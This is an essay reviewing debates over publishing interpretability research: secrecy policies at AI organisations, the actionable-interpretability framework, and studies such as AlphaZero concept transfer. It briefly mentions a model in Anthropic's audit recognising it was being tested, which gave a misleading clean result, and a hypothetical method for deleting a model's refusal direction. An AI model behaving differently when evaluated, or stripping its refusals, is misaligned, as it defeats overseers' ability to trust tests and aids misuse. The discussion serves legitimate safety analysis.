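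The scheme is least helpful for the most dangerous findings. Suppose a theory would sharply cut the cost of training, and each reader outside the trusted circle has a 1% chance of using it. If 200 such people read a forum post, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will use the theory. With 2,000 readers, it is practically certain. For a finding this valuable, a forum is hardly safer than a conference, and only the private document offers much protection. Authors also can't fully control how far a public post spreads. Nanda's work on grokking spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

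Hobbhahn and Chan don't want beginners to agonise over this, because they think a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do much harm. Nanda agrees that newcomers worry about it far too much.

### Choosing safer projects instead

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked several researchers for their opinions, and printed the replies separately because they seemed too different to combine. The contributor most in favour of publishing, who signed only as Richard and is presumably Richard Ngo, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He ranks the danger so low that he suspects most objectors are following a moral rule rather than estimating consequences, and he is sceptical of applying new moral rules to such complex decisions.

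Casper questions whether mechanistic interpretability is the right category to worry about, since any basic research on machine learning could carry similar risks. He points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was already changing the world while people hastily debated whether it had been a good idea. He thinks it may be especially important to publish methods that make a network easier to interpret but worse at its task. He thinks researchers should often avoid projects that are too risky to publish, because other people could still misuse or copy the work, and that anyone who does take on risky work should have no financial stake in its success.

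Nanda also considers publication decisions less important than which projects researchers choose and what the field admires, though he does want researchers to think about publication. He thinks most research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing, and that researchers should usually pick something with a clearer benefit for alignment. He opposes secrecy because he thinks people need to get much better at interpretability, and that this will take a large field.

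Following Casper and Nanda's advice requires more foresight than deciding whether to publish. A researcher who starts to study attention heads can't know until the study is finished whether they explain an ability that every designer wants. But someone who has spent a year on a project has a strong career interest in judging the result harmless. An experienced outsider has less to lose, which is a good reason to follow Hobbhahn and Chan's advice and ask one.

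James Payor, commenting under the post, would have restricted even some of the field's best work. He admired Anthropic's research on Transformer circuits, which includes the induction heads paper, but thought publishing it had probably been pretty harmful. Another commenter thought publishing could be hugely valuable if it drew many researchers into the field. Payor replied that the same interest had inspired Hyena, and that invitation-only workshops would be a less harmful way to recruit. Hyena has not replaced the Transformer, so his example looks less alarming than it did in 2023.

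### A closed network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposes a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to push the capabilities frontier. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he said the commitment should last until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He also said he would create such a community if he had "magic coordination powers", which suggests he expected this to be difficult.

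Bushnaq wants researchers to start building institutions for keeping secrets before they have findings that need to be kept secret. He expects any insight crucial for alignment to also be useful for building a superintelligence, and he saw little infrastructure for organisations to discuss such insights securely. He suggests stronger norms of secrecy and nondisclosure agreements, even ones that rely only on honour. He fears that if researchers put this off, they will have to do it when they can least spare the time.

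Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* illustrates the work involved in keeping research private. Conjecture, an AI company, uses "infohazard" to mean information that could bring AGI sooner. It labels each project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while named groups may know about a private one. Each secret or private project has a document listing who has access, and one coordinator knows about them all. Before a private project becomes public, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still recruiting when it released the policy. Even revealing that the company uses a published technique for faster training counts as a likely infohazard, because this would draw attention to the technique.

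Conjecture also uses a calculation to explain why it restricts information among its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, the figure drops to 21%. Soares wants a large community, and in a community of 200 people who are each 99% reliable, the chance would be about 13%.

These figures assume that everyone knows every secret and that people leak independently. A network could keep its secrets better by telling members only what they need to know, but then they would no longer be sharing freely. Members could also break their commitment without leaking anything, because a researcher who understands why one neural network works can't easily forget it when designing another, perhaps for a new employer.

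Payor had no worked-out plan for keeping findings within a trusted group that spans several organisations. He mostly meant that people should keep work inside a single research group, though he wondered about a version of arXiv or LessWrong where authors choose their readers. A commenter on Soares's post warned that if the researchers who worry about alignment hold back, the fastest progress may come from teams that share freely and believe more capable systems will be aligned automatically.

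Soares thinks secrecy would hinder the field's growth now, but will become appropriate before interpretability starts to produce serious capability improvements. He doesn't say how to recognise when that point has come. A researcher who waits for clear evidence of such improvements may see it only after someone else has used interpretability findings to design a new architecture.

### What secrecy costs

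Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Jørgensen and Hansen could challenge sparse autoencoders' poor scores on AxBench because they could study the same kind of tool on a publicly available model. If Wu and colleagues had shared those scores only with a few friends, a developer might have abandoned the tools without hearing the objection. Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers check and explain their work more carefully when they expect to publish it.

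Keeping research private also keeps people out of the field. Newcomers usually don't receive private documents, and publishing is the most obvious way for an unknown researcher to get an organisation's attention. Academics need papers for their careers. One commenter on the post, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, thought that colleagues would take up interpretability if it was interesting or prestigious. Since they would publish something anyway, the commenter preferred that it be interpretability. But the commenter admitted that these academics would gravitate towards dual-use topics, and that recruiting many of them would weaken LessWrong's influence over what people publish. Growing the field through open publication could therefore make it harder to restrict publication later.

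Another commenter thought published findings might settle old disagreements about how difficult alignment is. That could help governments regulate AI even if it didn't make alignment any easier.

In a comment under Soares's post, the LessWrong user 1a3orn preferred a world with capabilities six months further ahead and good inspection tools to a slower one without them. 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they expect one big insight to solve interpretability. A small group might find such an insight in private, but the solution might instead be an excellent software package that everyone uses alongside PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Such a package needs many users to become good.

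H3 drew on a published idea, while safety tools such as the sleeper-agent detector have not made any model more capable. This is a reason to share tools widely and be more careful about publishing general explanations, although a good enough tool will eventually produce such explanations.

A simple calculation shows how much a policy of secrecy would have to achieve. Let *T* be the number of years until a dangerous system arrives if researchers publish openly, *D* the delay that secrecy causes, and *c* the proportion by which it slows safety research. Secrecy gives safety researchers more useful time if (1 − *c*)(*T* + *D*) is greater than *T*, or:

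*D* > *cT* / (1 − *c*)

If *T* is five years and keeping everything private slows safety research by 10%, the delay has to exceed 6.7 months. With training efficiency tripling each year, withholding findings would cause that much delay only if they would have improved efficiency by about 84% and nobody else discovered them in the meantime. Hyena's gain was about 21%, even on generous assumptions. If researchers instead withheld only a few results and slowed safety research by 0.5%, a delay of about nine days would be enough. Selective withholding is therefore much easier to justify than general secrecy, if researchers can identify the right results to withhold.

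### What organisations do

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) states that the company generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. It classes mechanistic interpretability separately, as "alignment science", which covers work that evaluates and tries to understand models. But Olah wrote in a LessWrong comment that Anthropic does not consider any area of research safe to publish as a whole. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe.

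The general theory of feature storage would probably need such a review. It would help people understand models, but it might also make language models more efficient, and Anthropic classes research that does this as capabilities work.

*On Closed Door AI Safety Research* (2025) adds accounts from people inside AI companies. In late 2023, a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told the post's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. A second employee, a lead researcher, later said that staff were generally free to publish but had to weigh a result's usefulness against the work of writing it up. The author thinks ordinary reasons like this explain most unpublished safety research.

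The post also mentions an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former employees told the newspaper that the company had become particularly wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The post does not connect the embargo to interpretability.

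Some smaller organisations keep their research secret by default. Apollo Research tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), describes a form of differential publishing in which every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and staff have to justify lowering it. An earlier version, published when Hobbhahn was director, gives the reason more fully. Apollo feared that it might discover something fundamental about how AI works that would speed up progress without making it proportionally safer. It also promised to actively publish everything it judged safe. Conjecture likewise starts a project as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities.

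Goodfire's restrictions apply to its product. Before releasing Ember, a tool for steering models, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour, though safety researchers can request access to them. This guards against misuse of the tool, the usual dual-use concern, but does little to slow AI development. The company's safety statement contains no rule for withholding research findings, and Goodfire continues to publish technical material, including a February 2026 article on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

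None of these policies and accounts identifies an interpretability finding that an organisation withheld because it might advance capabilities. This is only weak evidence that such withholding is rare, since an organisation that successfully kept a finding private would leave little public evidence of it.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to withhold safety research. *On Closed Door AI Safety Research* describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that autonomous vehicle makers were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. An AI company could withhold research for the same reason but cite caution, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was real.

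Conjecture tells its staff to be open about keeping secrets. If someone asks directly about a secret, staff should say that a policy prevents them from answering and explain why the policy exists. AI companies could go further and report each year how many interpretability results they withheld, and whether the reason was safety, competition or the effort of writing them up.

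## Judging interpretability by what it lets people do

Decisions about publishing depend on what other people could do with a finding. Orgad and colleagues propose to judge all interpretability research by what people can do with it, though they mostly mean good uses. They think the field has enough methods but lacks an agreed measure of success. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to improve on a benchmark before many people notice it. An interpretability paper can be published for a new method that nobody has applied to anything, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering".

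In 2025 several of them organised a workshop on actionable interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. The share would presumably be higher elsewhere, since these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on that topic. But one complaint was enough to count a paper. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each reviewer would have flagged only about 8% of papers.

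### What makes a finding actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". A better way to train sparse autoencoders doesn't qualify by itself, because only interpretability researchers want one. An action here is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight. For example, a bank might learn that its credit model relies heavily on applicants' postcodes, and stop using them. That wouldn't count as an action in this sense if the bank's lawyers had already ordered the change.

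That last condition is strict, and not all of the paper's own examples clearly meet it. The paper cites the Mamba architecture as a success for interpretability, but nobody knows whether Gu and Dao would have arrived at the design without the work on induction heads.

The paper rates work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to an exact procedure at the top. Validation is how well somebody has tested the action, with evidence of a benefit outside interpretability. Most existing work is low on both, according to a companion post to the paper, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026).

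Work that ranks low on both scales can lead to higher-ranked work. Geva and colleagues (2021) described certain layers of a Transformer as a kind of lookup table, in which one set of weights recognises a pattern and another supplies the associated information. They recommended no particular use. Meng and colleagues (2022) drew on this description to edit individual facts in a model's weights without retraining it, and showed that the edits worked. Orgad and colleagues place the earlier paper near the bottom of both scales and the later one near the top. They call exploratory work like Geva's imperative for the field, and want actionability to be a common criterion for judging research but not a requirement for every project.

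Other work is concrete but untested. King and colleagues (2025), for example, used sparse autoencoders on models of geophysical systems. The paper lists this among unproven proposals for checking scientific models.

### Who acts, and what they change

The same finding can be useless to one person and valuable to another, so Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name their audience. They distinguish five:

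| Audience | What they might do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Remove bad training data, strengthen or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual examples, methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning, change how they work | Explanations in the terms of their own field |
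| End users | Accept or override an answer | A plain reason, controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

They also sort actions by what each one affects. Some actions modify a model's output through its training data, prompt, weights or activations. Newman and colleagues (2025), for instance, made a model hallucinate less by having it write many answers, using its internal signals of truthfulness to choose among them, and training it on the chosen ones.

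Other actions change how people use a model without changing the model itself. Prenosil and colleagues (2025) combined GPT-4 with a rule-based system to extract information from medical reports, so that radiologists could trace how the system reached a result. Chen and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard that shows users what a model has inferred about them as they chat with it. Users valued the dashboard for exposing biased behaviour.

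The remaining category is actions that shape future practice, such as writing regulations, designing the next architecture, or learning from a model that is better than any person at its task. Regulatory use is the least developed of these. The European Union's AI Act requires explanations for some high-risk systems, but regulators also want to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. The paper calls such verification largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

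### How to tell whether it worked

Researchers often compare an interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve" and want anyone who claims to improve a model's output to compare the result with prompting and finetuning, as AxBench did for steering.

They add three further tests for this kind of action. An explanation should be *faithful*. If researchers think they have found the part of a model that compares two items when it sorts a list, intervening on that part should swap those items and leave the rest of the list in order. The explanation should also *generalise* to other models and settings without anyone having to rediscover it. Finally, it should be *specific*. If a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the tone without altering the facts or lowering the model's scores on unrelated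 tasks.

Explanations for people need different tests. The most direct is whether people do a task better when they see the explanation, which usually takes an experiment with human subjects. Earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help. People also have to understand the explanation, and they may not even if it is perfectly faithful. One benchmark, FIX, checks whether explanations match concepts that experts already use, such as the clinical score doctors use to rate organ failure. Finally, the explanation should stay much the same when somebody reruns the method or changes the input slightly, since a doctor can't act on reasons that vary from one run to the next.

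For policy, interpretability is judged by whether it lets regulators and safety teams govern AI with less disruption than blunt tools such as pausing deployment would cause. By this measure, an insight that only a few specialists can read off a neuron visualisation has little value, however deep it is.

### A safety finding and a performance finding

Two of the paper's lesser-known examples show how the scheme handles each goal. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model. For example, it might make an image classifier label any picture with a certain sticker as a goldfish. Casper and colleagues (2024) held a competition to test whether interpretability tools could help people detect backdoors. The tools generate images that show what a network responds to, and a person may recognise the sticker in one of them.

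The performance case concerns models that answer questions from a set of retrieved documents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) found that a model pays more attention to the relevant document even when its answer doesn't use that document. They therefore used the attention scores to reorder the documents before the model answered.

| | Detecting backdoors | Reordering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safety | Performance |
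| Who acts | Auditor or developer | Deployment engineer |
| What they do | Reject or repair the classifier | Put the documents in a new order |
| Type of action | Deployment and use | Modifying output |
| Validation | People detected 49% of backdoors | Better answers from retrieved documents |
| Alternative to beat | Tests of the classifier's behaviour | A better search engine |

Both are concrete and have some validation. Neither gets extra credit for its goal, so a project that halves the number of backdoors an audit misses could score the same as one that halves the number of wrong answers a search tool gives. Orgad and colleagues don't say how to compare the size of different kinds of benefits.

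The scheme is more demanding about evidence. The paper reports that the backdoor tools did significantly better than methods that attribute a decision to examples in a dataset. By the paper's own standard, this comparison is too lenient, because it only measures interpretability methods against each other. An auditor deciding whether to buy the tools would also need to see how many backdoors a team finds by feeding the classifier many altered pictures.

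The paper's own example of a highly concrete and well-validated safety case, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is harder to classify. Anthropic learned from steering the model during the tests that a clean result was misleading, but it released the model. The finding counts as actionable only if it changed some decision, such as which tests the company would trust next time.

### Which humans are at the centre?

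Orgad and colleagues describe their framework as "centered on human users". They don't define the phrase, but their list of audiences suggests that they mean people who use the findings, whether or not they use the model. An engineer who uses the findings to delete bad robot demonstrations is a user in this sense, even if nobody has explained a model's decision to her.

This is the main difference from earlier human-centred research, in which the human usually receives an explanation. Miller (2019), as the paper summarises him, argued that researchers had neglected decades of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things, and that they should consider the recipient and the social setting. His advice would help someone explain a loan refusal better, but it has little bearing on whether an engineer should edit a model's weights.

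Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) warned that without clear criteria, researchers might favour methods that appeal to intuition over methods with practical value. Orgad and colleagues share this worry and add the narrower test that evaluation should focus on the particular decisions and interventions an insight makes possible.

Much of the work on explainable AI had another aim, users' trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that made trust its central objective. The paper treats better model performance and easier debugging as secondary benefits. It also cites a study by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems, which found that most did little to help people make sense of the AI.

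Trust is a poor target because an explanation can raise it without improving anyone's decisions. Suppose a diagnostic model is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who trusts it completely gets 90 right. If explanations lead a second doctor to correct 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly overrule the model in 3 of the other 90 cases, she gets 93 right despite trusting the model less. The paper therefore asks for "better-calibrated trust" and would judge the explanation by how many cases the doctor gets right.

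Researchers who put users at the centre may also need help from outside their field. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an attendee's account of the ICML workshop, argues that the speakers said too little about this. Its example is a simple, readable model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at *low* risk of death. The rating reflected a correlation in the hospital data, not a protective effect of asthma, and a hospital that relied on it to send these patients home could have killed some of them. The author doubts that anyone could easily automate the insight a medical professional brings to interpreting such a model. The workshop's final speaker, Eric Wong, had worked with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare.

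*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system intended to lower this barrier. Experts would ask about a model's behaviour, get answers in their own field's terms and request specific corrections, without needing to know how AI systems work internally. The proposal is so far a research agenda, with eight linked questions that researchers would have to answer first.

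### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A finding can be actionable without making any model safer or better. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas used by the program AlphaZero but not by people. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

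The method starts from a choice. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, so the researchers could pair the line it preferred with a line it judged worse. They then searched for a direction *v* in the network's activations *z* that separated the two at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred line) > *v* · *z*ₜ(worse line)

Many directions satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most of the entries zero. When AlphaZero chose a line because it *avoided* something, they reversed the inequality.

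Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar to people, and two filters removed them. To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and it improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct a direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

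In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, mattered some moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces. White was better after that exchange only because the Black pawn had advanced, and would otherwise have been lost.

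Four grandmasters who have held world championship titles took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
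|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because whole-number changes with that average and that pattern of rises and falls can't have a standard error much below 0.32. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

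The larger problem is that the study had no control for the grandmasters, though it used random positions as a control for the AI student. The grandmasters may have learned particular concepts, or they may just have learned to look for stranger moves after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. As a control, half the players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles chosen without using the concept directions. Strong players already learn from chess programs in roughly this way, so an interpretability method has to beat that.

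Orgad and colleagues rate this study as both highly concrete and highly validated. The concreteness rating is fair, but the validation rating is generous by their own criteria, because the study shows that grandmasters improved but not how much of the improvement required looking inside AlphaZero.

The AlphaZero study remains a good example of what researchers would miss if they measured only safety or performance. It did not improve AlphaZero's play or make anyone safer, but four of the best chess players in the world may have learned something from it. Been Kim, who co-wrote this study and the 2017 paper with Doshi-Velez, gave the opening talk at the ICML workshop. According to the attendee's account, she wanted to reserve "interpretability" for moving knowledge from machines to people, and to use "controllability" for bringing a machine's representations closer to human ones. By her definitions,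 most of the dispute between safety and performance is about controllability.

### What the framework says about dual use

Orgad and colleagues cite Segerie, Soares, and Shovelain and Mckernon for the dual-use objection. They reply in one sentence, saying that they argue for a broader framework that covers both safety and performance improvements. They state their preference but give an opponent no reason to agree.

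Other parts of the paper even support the opponent's worry that interpretability could speed progress towards dangerous AI. The paper lists architecture among the five areas where interpretability is likely to have an advantage, because understanding could "accelerate progress" by narrowing the range of designs worth trying and saving labour and computation.

A rebuttal would therefore have to show that such gains don't bring dangerous systems appreciably closer, or that the research helps safety enough to make up for it. To show the first, the framework's defenders would have to estimate how much sooner such systems would arrive, or limit the claim to safer kinds of performance work. The paper lists failures that persist as models grow: hallucination, bias, vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Limiting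 the claim to fixing these would not exclude risky work, even though fixing them doesn't involve building larger models, because a model that could keep learning on the job without forgetting would be a major advance in capabilities.

The second kind of rebuttal is more promising. A tool that has to beat prompting for paying customers faces harder tests than one that only its inventors use, so safety auditors could rely on it more. Making the case would require a tool that developers improved for commercial reasons and that later caught a problem in a safety audit. Goodfire and Rakuten's monitoring work is a start, but it concerned customers' personal data, and no audit has yet depended on it.

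### Harm to people who are not users

None of the paper's criteria covers harm to people who use neither the finding nor the model. Suppose someone finds the direction in a model's activations that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and publishes code to delete it. The action is exact and easy to validate. It might also work better than finetuning, apply to many models and leave their other abilities intact, in which case it would pass every test the paper sets for actions that modify output. Passing the specificity test would make the action more harmful, because a model that keeps its other abilities is more useful to a criminal.

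Orgad and colleagues say that actions "ideally" lead to improvements such as better safety, and they surely wouldn't welcome this one. But their method for scoring a finding doesn't include that preference. It covers outsiders only through policymakers and auditors, who may act on their behalf, and the test for those audiences is mainly whether interpretability makes oversight practical and cheap. Older research on *algorithmic recourse* gave one group of outsiders a more central place. It studies what a person could change to get a different decision, such as how much more a loan applicant would have to earn. The applicant doesn't operate the bank's model and isn't on Orgad and colleagues' list of audiences, unless one stretches "end users" to include him.

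The framework also doesn't account for damage to interpretability tools. Newman and colleagues used a model's internal signals of truthfulness to choose its training data, and under the framework their method counts as a success because hallucinations fell. They don't address whether a probe for truthfulness would still work on the finished model, which a safety auditor would want to know before praising the result.

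Other papers recognise some of these dangers. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies might use interpretability for their own interests at the expense of safety, and note that private research teams strongly influence the field. Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with the actionability paper, group the risks of mechanistic interpretability into four categories: false confidence, failure in deployment, malicious exploitation, and resources taken from other work. They do not list faster progress towards dangerous systems as a category.

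Orgad and colleagues could easily add a question to their paper's checklist about who would be harmed if many people took the proposed action. They could also reasonably refuse, because they set out to measure usefulness, not to make a moral judgment. Virologists similarly judge an experiment by its quality and let a biosafety committee decide whether anyone should do it. But then interpretability researchers can use actionability only to judge how well their work on performance went, not to decide whether they should do it.

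### Practical problems and deep understanding

A position paper for ICML 2026, *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, starts from a different disagreement. Some researchers want to apply simple techniques to safety problems now, while others want to build new tools and theories that might explain networks properly. The paper compares this with a long debate in the economics of innovation about how to divide effort between basic and applied science, and adopts the view of the political scientist Donald Stokes that the same research can be both. His best-known example is Louis Pasteur, who founded much of microbiology while working on practical problems such as spoiled wine.

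In interpretability, use-inspired research means choosing a practical problem and trying to understand it deeply. Researchers hope to find a solution that generalises and has known limits, so that people can tell where it should work. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several directions made the model stop mentioning that it was in a test, but not all of them changed its behaviour. A purely practical auditor would use a direction that worked, while a use-inspired researcher would also try to find out why the others failed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether that direction will work on the next model.

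The paper keeps safety as the leading goal but also mentions "other socially beneficial goals". That phrase excludes a tool for stripping out a model's refusals, which is clearly useful to somebody but not a social benefit. Orgad and colleagues have no such restriction. The phrase doesn't resolve the dispute over performance, however, because a cheaper model may benefit society, and the dual-use objection is about whether it does on balance.

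The two proposals also measure different things. Stokes classified research by whether it seeks understanding and whether it has a use in view, while the two actionability scales, concreteness and validation, both concern use. A project could therefore reach the top of both scales while teaching people little about the model. Samuel Marks's definition of interpretability in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* excludes one such case. It covers techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, so a probe used only as a black-box classifier doesn't count, even if it catches many harmful conversations.

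### Does scoring by results crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the problem goes beyond definitions. It criticizes the Google DeepMind team's pragmatic approach, but its argument applies to any proposal to judge the study of model internals by practical results. The author imagines two scoreboards, one recording whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and the other recording whether a chosen metric improved. Supporters of the pragmatic approach hope to keep both, but the author expects the second to take priority because improvement on a metric is easier to measure than understanding.

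The competition is also uneven. Suppose a team spends three weeks locating where a model represents a user's age and uses this to cut biased answers by 5%. A colleague writes a prompt in an afternoon and cuts them by 6%. By that metric, the first team wasted three weeks, although only it learned anything about the model. If funders reward the metric alone, they will stop paying for such work, and only projects that beat a prompt will survive. On this view, researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

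The post's main example is *natural language autoencoders*, a method Anthropic announced in May 2026 that trains Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. In the passage the post quotes, Anthropic's researchers admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the text may describe structure that isn't there. The author thinks the method fails on both counts, because it doesn't explain the mechanism and because a safety team that reads "the model suspects a test" may be reading something made up.

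Orgad and colleagues partly answer this by requiring explanations to be faithful. A researcher could remove a model's representation of being tested and see whether the translated text stops mentioning tests. If it doesn't, the text fails the paper's faithfulness requirement, however popular the tool becomes. They also argue that a successful application is evidence of understanding, because an explanation that is only an artefact of the analysis should fail when someone acts on it. This is true of some actions, but less so of a learned method such as representation finetuning, which can work well without anyone knowing what the learned changes mean.

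They can't easily answer the worry about incentives, because they want to change incentives. They ask reviewers to reward actionable work alongside explanatory depth, and the critic predicts that reviewers will find actionability much easier to see. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes another ICML position paper, which calls instead for work on foundations. At the 2025 workshop, which was devoted to practical use, one panellist said that anyone who didn't believe in the scientific understanding that interpretability promises could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, but all the panellists then conceded that the matter was more complicated.

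In a few years, the workshop's organisers could check whether the submissions that reviewers had called insufficiently actionable led to as many working tools as the rest. If they did, reviewers would have little reason to hold a missing application against a new paper. If they led to far fewer, critics of curiosity-driven research would have better evidence than they have now.
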